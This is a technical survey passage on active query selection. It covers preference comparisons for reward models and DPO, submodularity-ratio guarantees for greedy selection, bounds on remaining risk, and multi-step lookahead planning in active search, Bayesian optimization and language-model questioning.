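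log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀV⁻¹x).

The best comparisons under this rule are between responses that have very different features but nearly equal chances of winning. Two identical responses score zero because x is zero.

If the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every comparison, log det V is submodular. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to show that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best set's value. The formula doesn't include the answers, so the selection doesn't adapt to them.

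Because the value is a logarithm, a learner that reaches 63% of the best possible value can be left with more uncertainty than the percentage suggests. With ten features and a best possible value of 20, its region of plausible weights would be about 40 times as large as at the best value, or 1.4 times as wide in each direction.

But the true p is unknown, and a learner who re-estimates it after each answer loses this guarantee. If a comparison looks 95% certain, its factor is 0.05, but surprising answers to other comparisons can move the estimate to 50% and raise the factor to 0.25. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) uses a greedy rule of this kind, in which the matrix depends on the answers. The paper notes that the rule is only analogous to D-optimal design, and its proofs do not use the analogy.

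Other results bound the error directly. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With d features and n answers, the error in the predicted log-odds of each preference shrinks like d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The proof assumes that only the last layer matters and that the prompts and responses are diverse enough. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves a lower bound of the same order on a different measure, how far the trained model's reward falls short of the best.

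These theorems assume that the model includes the true reward, and some make further assumptions. For example, the preprint of *ActiveDPO* (2025), which allows non-linear rewards, assumes that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Under the logistic model, people would then choose even a clearly better response at most 88% of the time.

### Tests against random selection

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a linear reward on top of it, requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than rewards trained using random selection, D-optimal design or three other methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved little afterward, while choosing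 the comparisons closest to a tie started slowly and caught up.

They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models scored the results, and the new rule did better than all five alternatives, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so its noise is effectively persistent.

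Near-ties may be the wrong pairs to ask about if the goal is a better language model rather than an accurate reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) prioritizes pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier work found such pairs good for fine-tuning. It reports matching or beating static methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026), which uses the language model itself to choose the comparisons, also reports beating existing selection methods on several models and datasets.

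By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear null result. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters online, using the same number of labels for each selection method. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs in how often judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

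Active selection did help where training was fragile. When Gemma-2B, a small model, learned to avoid harmful responses, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The losses varied widely between runs (the standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1) because only some runs collapsed.

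Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well. Their experiment is good evidence against using this method by default. It is weaker evidence against greedy selection in general, because it tested only one rule, which favours large gaps and does not maximize information. AI judges also supplied all the labels at far less than the cost of expert labels, so there was less to gain from choosing pairs carefully to save labels.

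Uncertainty estimates may matter as much as the rule that uses them. *RewardUQ* (2026) found that these estimates depend on how the reward model is initialized, and that most earlier work would probably have done better starting from a model already tuned to judge responses.

### Annotators who disagree

Language-model datasets usually pool answers from many people. Suppose half the annotators prefer response A and half prefer B, and each picks their favourite 95% of the time. The pooled answers split evenly, so a learner with a single reward function will treat A and B as tied. A query rule that favours near-ties will keep selecting this pair, even though more answers will not break the tie.

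The independence assumption fails here too. Two answers to the same question agree about 90% of the time if they come from the same person, but only 50% of the time if they come from different people. A learner can therefore find out what one person wants by repeating a question to them, but it has to ask new people to find out how the group divides. If it doesn't record who gave each answer, it can't distinguish a group whose members disagree from one whose members are each indifferent.

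Batches have the same weakness, because giving one batch of queries to several people makes sense only if they want roughly the same thing. Eight of Biyik and colleagues' ten participants had similar driving preferences, but the tossing preferences fell into four groups. Three people wanted the near basket, and most of the others wanted the far one. A single reward fitted to all ten would have served some of them badly.

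Choosing the annotator as well as the question is a partial solution. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this with a D-optimal design that accounts for differences in expertise, and proves that with enough data its estimates are at least as precise as those from choosing only the questions or only the annotators. But annotators can also differ in taste. If the model assumes that they differ only in how reliably they follow one shared reward, a careful annotator with unusual preferences looks like a careless one, and the learner will stop asking them.

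## Objectives that are only nearly submodular, 2011–2026

The 63% guarantees require diminishing returns, which many useful objectives lack. In an example from *Learning-To-Measure* (2025), a chest X-ray is informative only after an electrocardiogram. A greedy learner may therefore never order the X-ray. But some objectives violate diminishing returns only slightly, and a weaker guarantee often holds for them.

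### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied how to pick k variables from a long list so that a linear formula predicts another variable as well as possible. Two variables can predict poorly on their own but well together, so the quality of the prediction is not submodular. Das and Kempe measured how far an objective f departs from submodularity with the *submodularity ratio*, γ. It is the smallest value of

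(sum of the gains from adding each item of S to L separately) / (gain from adding all of S to L at once),

where L is any part of the greedy set and S is any set of at most k other items. If f is submodular, the separate gains always add up to at least the joint gain, and γ counts as 1. If some items are worth more together than separately, γ can be lower.

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, gives two examples for information gain. In the first, Y is the sum of two measurements and noise, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Either measurement alone gives 0.292 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.792, so γ is 0.584/0.792, or 0.74. In the second, Y records whether two fair coins landed differently. Like the paired findings in the ReCAP example, the coins are informative only together, so γ is 0.

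The ratio changes one line of the 1978 proof. The separate gains of the best k items now add up to at least γ times the remaining gap, instead of the whole gap, so the best single item closes at least γ/k of it. After k greedy steps, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the gap remains, and the greedy set achieves at least

1 − e^(−γ)

of the best value.

| γ | Guaranteed share with k items | Greedy items needed for a 63% guarantee |
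|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | k |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2k |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10k |

The last column assumes that γ stays the same for the larger greedy sets.

Finding the submodularity ratio γ exactly takes an exhaustive search. Das and Kempe proved that in their problem γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of any 2k variables, but computing that eigenvalue is also NP-hard. The bound can also be far too low. In their data, the variables were so strongly correlated that the covariance matrices were close to singular, yet γ was much larger than the bound.

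Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, sharpened the bound with a second number, the *curvature* α. An item's gain never falls below a fraction 1 − α of what it was in a smaller set. If α is 0, gains never fall at all. The guarantee becomes

(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ)).

With γ = 0.5, the bound is 39% for α = 1, 44% for α = 0.5 and 50% as α approaches 0. Bian and colleagues also constructed objectives on which greedy selection achieves exactly this bound, so no better bound is possible using γ and α alone. Computing the full γ and α took too long even in problems with 12 or 14 items, so they computed versions that use only the sets the greedy algorithm visits.

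### From sets to policies

For adaptive questioning, Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, replaced the set S with a policy. Their *adaptive submodularity ratio* is the smallest value of

Σ P(π asks e | ψ) · Δ(e | ψ) / Δ(π | ψ)

over all histories of answers ψ up to a given length and all policies π that ask at most k questions. The numerator gives every query the gain it has now, weighted by the chance that π will ask it. The denominator is what π would really gain, including any queries that become more valuable along the way. The ratio is 1 for all histories and depths exactly when the objective is adaptive submodular.

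If no query has a negative expected gain, ℓ greedy queries achieve at least

1 − e^(−γℓ/k)

of the value of the best k-query policy. The proof is the one for adaptive submodular objectives, with a factor of 1/γ in its middle step.

An earlier definition, by Kusner in 2014, used sets instead of policies, and Fujii and Sakaue showed that no guarantee follows from it. The earlier example with a prize in one of 100 boxes shows why. For any fixed set of queries, the chance of winning is the sum of the chances for each box in the set, so the set-based ratio is 1. But the greedy learner opens two boxes and wins 2% of the time, while the best policy first asks where the prize is and always wins. That policy opens each box with probability 0.01, and each box has a current gain of 0.01, so the numerator of the policy-based ratio is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, and the denominator is 1. The guarantee therefore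 falls to about 1%, which is consistent with the greedy learner's 2%.

Fujii and Sakaue could bound the ratio in an advertising problem. A company shows advertisements one at a time and sees which customers each one wins over. The chances that different advertisements win the same customer may depend on each other in any way, but customers don't influence one another. With k advertisements, the ratio is then at least

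(k + 1) / (2k),

which is 0.75 for two advertisements, 0.55 for ten and always above 1/2. The greedy policy therefore achieves at least 39% of the best value.

This bound on the ratio is exact. Suppose a company has one customer and ten advertisements, exactly one of which, chosen at random, works. The company shows them one by one until the customer buys, for a total gain of 1. On average it shows 5.5 advertisements, each with an initial expected gain of 0.1, so the ratio is (5.5 × 0.1) / 1 = 0.55. The ratio is below 1 because each failure makes the remaining advertisements more likely to work.

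If customers do influence one another, the ratio can fall towards zero. In a version of Fujii and Sakaue's example, 10,001 people stand in a line, and each passes a product on to the next with probability 99%. If a link fails, the next person would accept the product from a personal adviser instead. The company gives the product to the first person, watches where the chain stops, gives the product to the next person's adviser, and repeats this until everyone in line has it. At the start, choosing an adviser yields about two adoptions. Once the chain has stopped just before that adviser's client, the same choice yields about 100. The ratio is about 0.03, and it approaches zero in longer lines with suitably chosen failure rates.

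Yet the greedy policy makes the choices just described. A low ratio means only that the theorem's guarantee is weak, and the greedy policy may still do well.

### Why nobody computes the ratio for real questions

The ratio is easy to calculate for the earlier example of two candidate rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The policy that makes the ratio smallest asks a second question only after a surprising first answer, which raises the next gain from 0.21 to 0.53 bits. For policies of at most two questions, the ratio is

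(0.211 + 0.18 × 0.211) / (0.211 + 0.18 × 0.531) = 0.81.

It drops to 0.63 after one unsurprising answer and to 0.59 after two, because a surprise then raises the value of the next question by a larger factor. The theorem takes the minimum over all histories, so with a budget of two it guarantees 44% of the information that the best adaptive policy gains. Unlike the 63% guarantee for greedy information gain, this one holds against adaptive policies. But the minimum keeps falling as the budget grows, because longer budgets allow more one-sided histories and deeper policies.

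This calculation was short because all the questions were interchangeable. In general, checking that the ratio is at least some number requires searching, after every possible history, for a policy that violates that bound. This is a planning problem in which each query carries a penalty proportional to its current gain, and greedy selection was meant to avoid such planning. With a pool of 500,000 comparisons, there are about 10^17 policies with just two questions.

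Fujii and Sakaue show that if outcomes are independent and f depends only on the outcomes seen so far, the adaptive submodularity ratio is at least the smallest ordinary submodularity ratio over all fixed realizations. This does not apply to questions about a person's preferences, because the answers all depend on the same hidden weights and so are not independent.

Many papers therefore assume the properties their guarantees require. *FAST* (2026), on choosing sensors to detect a sudden change, assumes a positive submodularity ratio and warns that this does not follow from the model. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) chooses questions with a language model and assumes that the model's entropy is submodular, and its 63% guarantee depends on that assumption.

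On problems small enough to solve exactly, greedy selection usually does much better than its bound. Bingham solved 4,000 such problems and found that greedy information gain, with a penalty for cost, was almost always close to optimal. The accompanying theory gives a weaker guarantee, which with equal costs limits the greedy shortfall to e^(−γ) times the total information. As γ approaches 1, this limit approaches about 37% of the total, although Bingham describes it as vanishing.

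### Risk removed and risk left

All these guarantees concern the learner's gain. Users usually care more about the remaining error, which can be large even when the learner achieves a good share of the possible gain. Suppose the expected squared error starts at 100, and the best questions would reduce it to 1 while the greedy choices reduce it to 37. The greedy learner has achieved 64% of the best possible reduction, which satisfies the classical guarantee, but its remaining error is 37 times what the best questions would leave.

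The problem is clearest in Bayesian linear regression. The unknown weights θ have a normal prior, and the answer to a question with features x is x · θ plus normal noise. The *risk* is the sum of the posterior variances of the weights, which equals the expected squared error of the best estimate. Statisticians call a set of questions that minimizes this risk *A-optimal*.

Log-determinant designs have a submodular objective, but halving any weight's variance improves it by the same amount, even though halving a variance of 1 removes 100 times as much risk as halving a variance of 0.01.

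Chamon and Ribeiro (2017) showed in *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* that the reduction in risk is close to submodular when answers are noisy. If every weight has prior variance 1 and every question has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most s, their measure of closeness, which plays the role of γ, is at least 1/(1 + 2ks) for k questions. With ten questions, this guarantees that greedy selection achieves 56% of the best reduction for s = 0.01, but only 5% for s = 1.

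They also used the greedy rule to choose which of 1,620 films a new user should rate. Ten greedily chosen films predicted the user's other ratings with a mean absolute error of 2.3, and 35 or more brought it below 1.8. With randomly chosen films, the error stayed between 2.8 and 3.3, even with 50 films. Bian and colleagues found that greedy selection performed about as well as a standard optimization method on the same kind of problem and ran roughly 300 times faster.

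Neither paper could say how the greedy learner's remaining risk compares with the best. Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, proved the first such bound:

greedy risk ≤ (h_max + 1.582) × optimal risk.

h_max is the largest *initial leverage score* of any question. A question's leverage is the prior variance of its noise-free answer divided by the variance of the noise. If people's true ratings of a film and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the leverage is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the leverage is 100. Asking a question with leverage h divides the variance of its noise-free answer by 1 + h.

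### How the bound on remaining risk works

Mussmann's main step is to maximize the reciprocal of the risk. This doesn't change the greedy learner's choices, since the question that lowers the risk most also raises its reciprocal most. But if the greedy reciprocal is at least half of the best one, the greedy risk is at most twice the best one. Achieving at least half of the best reduction in risk would not guarantee such a bound.

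It remains to show that the reciprocal has a submodularity ratio of at least 1/(1 + h_max). Let A be the inverse covariance matrix after the answers so far, and let v be a question's features divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Each question gets a score,

t = |A⁻¹v|² / (current risk)².

A matrix form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that asking several questions together raises the reciprocal by at most the sum of their scores. Asking one question alone raises it by at least t/(1 + h), where t is the question's score and h is its current leverage. Leverage can only fall as answers come in, so h is at most h_max. The separate gains therefore add up to at least 1/(1 + h_max) of the joint gain.

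Putting this ratio into Das and Kempe's factor and inverting the result gives

1 / (1 − e^(−1/(1 + h_max))),

which is never more than h_max + 1.582. (The constant is 1/(1 − 1/e), the inverse of 63%.) Unlike Chamon and Ribeiro's ratio, this one does not get worse as the number of questions grows. The theorem also covers the average error of predictions on a set of test points.

Mussmann compared the bounds on 1,000 random questions, each with 20 features and a leverage of 1. The new bound guarantees that the greedy risk is at most 2.58 times the optimal risk for every budget. Chamon and Ribeiro's bound implies a lower limit on the optimal risk, but that limit is no longer informative after about ten questions. The limit from Bian and colleagues' bound is uninformative after just one question, when it is −1,908, because the risk cannot be negative.

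### An example where greedy questions leave 200 times the risk

Mussmann shows that the dependence on h_max is real by constructing a problem with four unknown weights, whose prior variances are 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47, and a budget of four questions. Four *single* questions each measure one weight with leverage 4. Four *mixed* questions each measure a combination of all four weights with a much higher leverage, h. Each combination adds and subtracts the weights in a different pattern, and these patterns let the four answers together determine every weight precisely.

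A single question about the first weight removes 4/5 of its variance, or 0.80. A mixed question, however precise, determines only one combination of the weights and removes at most 0.71. The greedy learner therefore asks the single question. The same comparison favours the single questions at every later step, though at the third step the margin is only 0.485 to 0.479. The learner ends up with four single answers, which divide every variance by 5. The four mixed questions would have divided every variance by 1 + h:

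| h | Risk left by greedy | Risk left by the mixed questions | Ratio | Greedy's share of the possible reduction | Mussmann's upper bound on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.572 | 0.260 | 2.2 | 88% | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.0283 | 20.2 | 81% | 101.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.572 | 0.00285 | 200.2 | 80% | 1,001.6 |

The greedy learner does well by the older measure, achieving at least 80% of the possible reduction in all three rows, but it does terribly by the new measure in the last row. The true worst case grows in proportion to h_max, and the upper bound is at most about five times too high. Using curvature would not tighten the bound, because Mussmann shows that the curvature of the reciprocal risk can be arbitrarily close to 1.

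### Comparisons with logistic noise

Mussmann's theorem covers only linear regression, although the paper's discussion once calls the model logistic. The difference matters for preference learning. In linear regression, the answers do not affect the remaining variance, so a fixed questionnaire can do as well as any adaptive policy, and a theorem about fixed sets of queries is enough.

With logistic comparisons, the remaining risk depends on the answers, and a surprising answer can raise it. If the two candidate rewards are one unit apart and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.09, and an answer that makes them equally likely raises it to 0.25. The best policy then depends on the answers, and a proof would need a ratio defined over policies.

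The reciprocal also loses its advantage. Suppose a policy leaves a risk of 0.25 half the time and 0.01 otherwise. Its average risk is 0.13, but the average of the reciprocal is 52, which corresponds to a risk of only 0.019. A guarantee on the average reciprocal would therefore not limit the average risk.

Part of the result carries over to a questionnaire written in advance. In a log-determinant design, each comparison enters the information matrix as a linear measurement with weight p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. If the learner fixes p at an initial guess for every pair, the approximate risk has the form that Mussmann analyses. With a guess of p = 1/2, the leverage of a comparison is a quarter of the prior variance of the reward difference. If that difference has a standard deviation of at most 2 for every pair, h_max is at most 1, and the greedy questionnaire is within a factor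 of 2.58 of the best one. If the standard deviation is at most 6, the factor is 10.6. These factors apply to the approximate risk, which can be far from the true risk when the initial guesses are poor.

By contrast, the information gained from a fixed set of logistic comparisons is exactly submodular, but the guarantee again applies only to the gain, not to the uncertainty that remains. If the best questionnaire would yield all 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,024 options, a learner with 63% of that information would still have 3.7 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely options.

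## Planning several questions ahead, 2002–2026

A learner with *lookahead* scores a question by both its immediate gain and what its answer would make possible later. Looking far enough ahead gives the best possible policy, but the computation grows so quickly that most research since 2002 has been about shortcuts.

### The recursion and its cost

Let V_h(ψ) be the largest expected gain that h more questions can bring, given the answers ψ so far. With no questions left, V_0(ψ) is 0. Otherwise,

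V_h(ψ) = max over e of [Δ(e | ψ) + Σ P(y | e, ψ) · V_(h−1)(ψ and y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y to question e. The first term is the immediate gain, and the second is the average value of the best continuation.

A greedy learner sets h to 1, which leaves only the first term. A learner with two-step lookahead sets h to 2, asks the question with the highest score, and recalculates the scores after each answer. If h covers all the questions left in the budget, the learner follows the best policy.

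With m questions and K possible answers to each, a search that looks h steps ahead examines about (mK)^h branches. For 100 yes-or-no questions, greedy selection, which looks one step ahead, examines 200 branches. Looking three steps ahead requires examining 8 million, and four steps 1.6 billion. The order of the answers doesn't affect what the learner knows, so storing and reusing results can reduce the 8 million to about 1.3 million, but the growth is still exponential in h.

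### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a lamp in a locked cellar is on. The lamp has two switches and is on exactly when both are in the same position. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The learner has two questions, and can use each one to check a switch or to ask one of several neighbours whether the lamp is on. Each neighbour is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

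Checking one switch gains no information, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. Asking one neighbour gains 0.28 bits, so the greedy learner does that first. It then asks a second neighbour, because checking a single switch would still gain nothing. The two answers together gain 0.46 bits, and the learner's final guess is right 80% of the time.

With two-step lookahead, the scores of the possible first questions are

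- neighbour: 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 bits;
- switch: 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The learner checks both switches and is always right. Checking both is also the best policy, because no plan can provide more than the 1 missing bit. Golovin and colleagues had blamed the same kind of complementarity for the failure of greedy information gain.

Looking two steps ahead is not always enough. Some staircases have three switches, and flipping any of them changes the lamp. Knowing only two of the positions then gives no information about whether the lamp is on. With three questions, two-step lookahead selects the same ones as the greedy rule, which go to three neighbours, and is right 90% of the time. Three-step lookahead selects the three switches and is always right.

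### The most that planning can gain

The greedy guarantees also limit how much planning can improve on the greedy policy. If the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, no plan with the same number of questions can achieve more than 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the greedy value. The limit is lower when there are few questions, at 1.33 for two and 1.42 for three.

In the example with two switches, planning gains 2.17 times as much information as the greedy rule. That is possible only because information gain is not adaptive submodular, so the limit doesn't apply.

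Even where the guarantee applies, a factor of 1.58 in value can correspond to a much larger factor in the number of questions. By the fixed-budget theorem, a greedy learner may need about 46 questions to be sure of achieving 99% of the value of the best ten-question plan. If each question requires a biopsy or a week of laboratory work, finding a better plan could justify a lot of computation.

The limit also applies to the learner's gains and only weakly constrains what remains. In Mussmann's regression example, the greedy learner removes 80% of the possible risk but leaves 200 times as much risk as the best questions would.

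### Doing the planning beforehand

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated questioning as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a general model of acting over time when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The learner's *belief state* is a probability distribution over utility functions. At each step the learner either asks another question, which has a cost, or makes a recommendation and stops. The value of a belief state P is

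V(P) = max{value of the best recommendation now, max over q of [−c(q) + γ · Σ P(r | q) · V(P_r)]},

where c(q) is the cost of question q, P_r is the belief after response r, and γ discounts later rewards. Unlike the recursion for a fixed budget, this one also determines when to stop.

One of Boutilier's examples has six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities around 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities around 0.05. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. Six of the available decisions each correspond to one pair and give each outcome in it a 50% chance. A seventh guarantees an outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

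Without any questions, each risky decision is worth 0.35 on average. Asking about one outcome can at best narrow the pairs down to two, and the better risky decision is then worth 0.725, still less than 0.75. Since no single answer can change the decision, greedy value of information asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome. Two or three error-free questions would find the right pair. At Boutilier's price of 0.02 per question, they cost about 0.05 on average and raise the final utility to 0.95, for a net value of about 0.90. (Boutilier's version also has a 3% error rate.)

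The belief states form a continuous space, so no table can list them all. Boutilier fitted a quadratic formula to the value of each type of question, using several hundred thousand simulated updates. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of this training took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took 0.57 seconds, or about 38 hours for the 240,000 updates. After training, choosing a question took hundredths of a second.

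The fitted formula was too inaccurate to be reliable. The policy often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and sometimes kept asking about one outcome after it had enough information to recommend the best decision. Boutilier called the results preliminary.

In *Question selection for multi-attribute decision-aiding* (2003), Holloway and White studied a related problem in which a facilitator knows how each option scores on several attributes, but not how much weight the decision-maker gives each attribute. Their dynamic-programming method guarantees that the expected cost of continuing optimally has a finite description, so a computer can potentially calculate it.

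### Exact plans for chains

Krause and Guestrin showed in 2009 that fast exact planning is possible when the unknowns form a chain, such as temperatures in a row of rooms where each room directly affects only its neighbours. Once the learner has measured one room exactly, measuring the rooms on its left reveals nothing more about those on its right. A computer can therefore plan for each stretch between two measurements separately, and a row of n rooms has only about n²/2 stretches.

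They also proved that planning is NP-hard, and probably much harder, for branching networks, even those without loops. Preference questions usually have a different structure, in which one hidden utility function influences every answer. In such models, even computing the expected value of a fixed set of questions can be intractable.

### Rollouts and batches

Most practical methods calculate the first step or two exactly and approximate the rest. A *rollout* tries each possible first question, simulates its answer, and then follows a simple rule, usually the greedy one, for the remaining questions. With 100 yes-or-no questions to choose from, ten left to ask, and 20 simulated futures per first question, this takes about 3.6 million evaluations, while the full tree of questions and answers would have about 10^23 branches.

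Apart from simulation error, a rollout never overestimates a question's value, because the simple rule cannot beat the best continuation. But it can underestimate the value badly. A greedy rollout finds the right plan with two switches, because the greedy rule checks the second switch after the first. It fails with three, because the greedy rule goes back to querying neighbours after checking the first switch.

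Another approximation assumes that after the next answer, the learner will choose all the remaining questions as a single batch. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) explains that this reduces the tree to a depth of two but gives the last layer many more branches. The method handles the three switches correctly because, once the learner has checked the first, the last two form a batch worth 1 bit.

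This approximation also underestimates the true value, because a learner who adapts to the answers can do at least as well as one who uses a fixed batch. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) compares several versions. The estimate is closest to the true value when the learner picks a separate best batch for each possible first answer, and further from it when one batch has to serve for all of them.

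The speed of the batch method depends on how hard it is to find the best batch. This generally requires a large search, but for one important problem it requires only sorting.

### Searching for rare items

In *active search*, the learner uses a limited number of tests to find as many members of a rare class as possible, such as compounds that bind to a protein. The value of a batch is the sum of its members' probabilities, so the best batch is the most probable items. In *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) used this to score each item by its own probability plus the expected value of the best batch that would follow.

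Suppose a laboratory has five tests left. Many ordinary compounds each have a 40% chance of being active, independently. One unusual compound has only a 20% chance, but if it is active, its four relatives are certain to be active too, and otherwise none of them is. Testing five ordinary compounds finds 2 active ones on average. Starting with the unusual compound finds

0.2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.28.

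The batch method starts with the unusual compound. Two-step lookahead starts with an ordinary one, because testing two ordinary compounds yields 0.80 finds on average, while starting with the unusual compound yields 0.72 over two tests. With only two tests left, the batch method would also choose ordinary compounds. It explores less as the budget runs out, without the user adjusting a setting.

Finding one active compound raises the chance that each relative is active from 20% to 100%, so the number of finds is not adaptive submodular and the limit of 1.58 does not apply. Jiang and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the best policy's expected finds. Their proof resembles Golovin and Krause's treasure hunt, with a small secret set of items in place of the puzzle and the maps. It assumes that the algorithm can use the probability model only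 to look up one item's probability at a time, given a set of labels. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) extends the result to learners who also have a cheaper test, even if that test is perfectly accurate.

The batch method has no guarantee, then, but it did well in experiments with 500 tests:

| Search | Greedy | Two-step lookahead | Batch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from one conference, among 39,788 | 141 | 155 | 189 |
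| Glass-forming alloys, among 118,678 | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Active compounds, first molecular description | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Active compounds, second molecular description | 255 | 261 | 276 |

The numbers are average finds, over 20 runs for the first two searches and over 120 protein targets with 20 runs each for the last two. The gain over greedy selection ranges from 34% for the papers to about 4% for the alloys. In the alloy search, 90% of the greedy learner's tests succeeded, so planning had little room to improve on it. In the search for papers, the batch method found fewer papers than nearly all the other methods during the first 80 tests, while it explored.

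Two-step lookahead was sometimes slightly worse than greedy selection. With 100 tests in the search for papers, it found 24.9 on average, compared with 25.5 for greedy selection.

The batch method takes about as much computation as two-step lookahead. Jiang and colleagues sped it up by calculating an upper limit on each item's score and skipping items that could not have the highest score. In the drug searches, this removed about 93% of the candidates and cut the time for an experiment from around a day to around an hour.

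### Imagined answers

Laboratories often test compounds in groups, so the planner must choose several before seeing any results. It can choose them one at a time, assuming a result for each before choosing the next. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) tried this on ten drug searches in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*.

When the results arrived one at a time, two-step lookahead found 281 active compounds and greedy selection found 270. When compounds were chosen in groups of five using imagined results, two-step lookahead found 237 to 253, depending on how the researchers filled in those results. Taking the five most probable compounds each time found 268. A version of the batch method that averaged over many possible sets of results found the most, 301.

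Two-step lookahead did worse than greedy selection once it had to build on results that had not been observed. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but the paper warns generally that planning relies on the model being correct and might hurt if it isn't.

In the lamp example, suppose the learner's wiring diagram may be out of date, in which case the two switch positions are unrelated to the lamp. If the diagram is right with probability q, checking both switches leads to a correct guess with probability (1 + q)/2. Asking neighbours gives 80%, so checking the switches is better only if q is above 0.6. A planner that assumes the diagram is right will check the switches even when q is below 0.6.

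### Finding the maximum of an expensive function

In *Bayesian optimization*, each query measures an unknown function at one point, and the learner tries to find a point where the function is highest. The function might give the strength of an alloy for each recipe. The usual greedy rule, *expected improvement*, picks the point expected to raise the best value found so far by the most.

The 2020 paper by Jiang, Karrer and colleagues made lookahead of up to four steps practical. Since a measurement can have infinitely many results, they used ten representative results for the first step, five for the second and three for the third. Solving the nested recursion would still be slow, because each choice depends on the best choices at all later levels. They therefore optimized all the decisions in the tree together, a problem with the same optimum as the nested one.

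They compared the methods on nine difficult test functions, with 100 runs on each. The score is the share of the distance between the best starting value and the true maximum that the learner closed:

| Method | Average score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two steps | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three steps | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four steps | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four steps, with one predicted result at each | 0.761 | 17.5 |
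| Twelve steps, with the last eleven as a batch | 0.763 | 15.6 |
| An earlier two-step method | 0.524 | 1,949 |

Most of the improvement came from the second step. The two approximations in the fifth and sixth rows did slightly better than four-step lookahead in less than a tenth of the time. The earlier two-step method took over half an hour per step and still did worse than greedy selection on average. It relies on finding the exact best second measurement for every possible first result, which is often unrealistic.

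The effect of lookahead varied widely between functions. On one, two-step lookahead raised the score from 0.35 to 0.83. On the eggholder function, the greedy rule scored 0.63, while two-, three- and four-step lookahead scored 0.48, 0.54 and 0.58. Jiang and colleagues could not tell why the average gains level off after three steps. The optimizer may fail to find good solutions in larger trees, or longer plans may rely too heavily on an inaccurate model.

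### Language models that plan their questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, applied lookahead to questions that a language model writes. The model proposes several questions and, for each, sorts the remaining possibilities into those that imply "yes" and those that imply "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for both groups, up to three steps ahead. Each question's score adds up the expected information gain over the resulting tree of questions, with a penalty for uneven splits.

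With GPT-4 and a known list of possibilities, the method had a higher success rate than simply prompting the model to ask questions. It raised the rate from 50.5% to 71.2% in Twenty Questions on a set of 111 items, from 72.3% to 88.0% in a set of medical dialogues, and from 43.7% to 67.3% in technical fault-finding.

These gains do not measure the value of lookahead alone, because the simple prompt also lacked the explicit scores and the sorting of possibilities. Hu and colleagues report that the method was already strong looking one step ahead and improved gradually up to three steps, where they stopped because of the cost. A version that explored fewer branches used about half as many tokens and solved 62.2% of the 111-item games.

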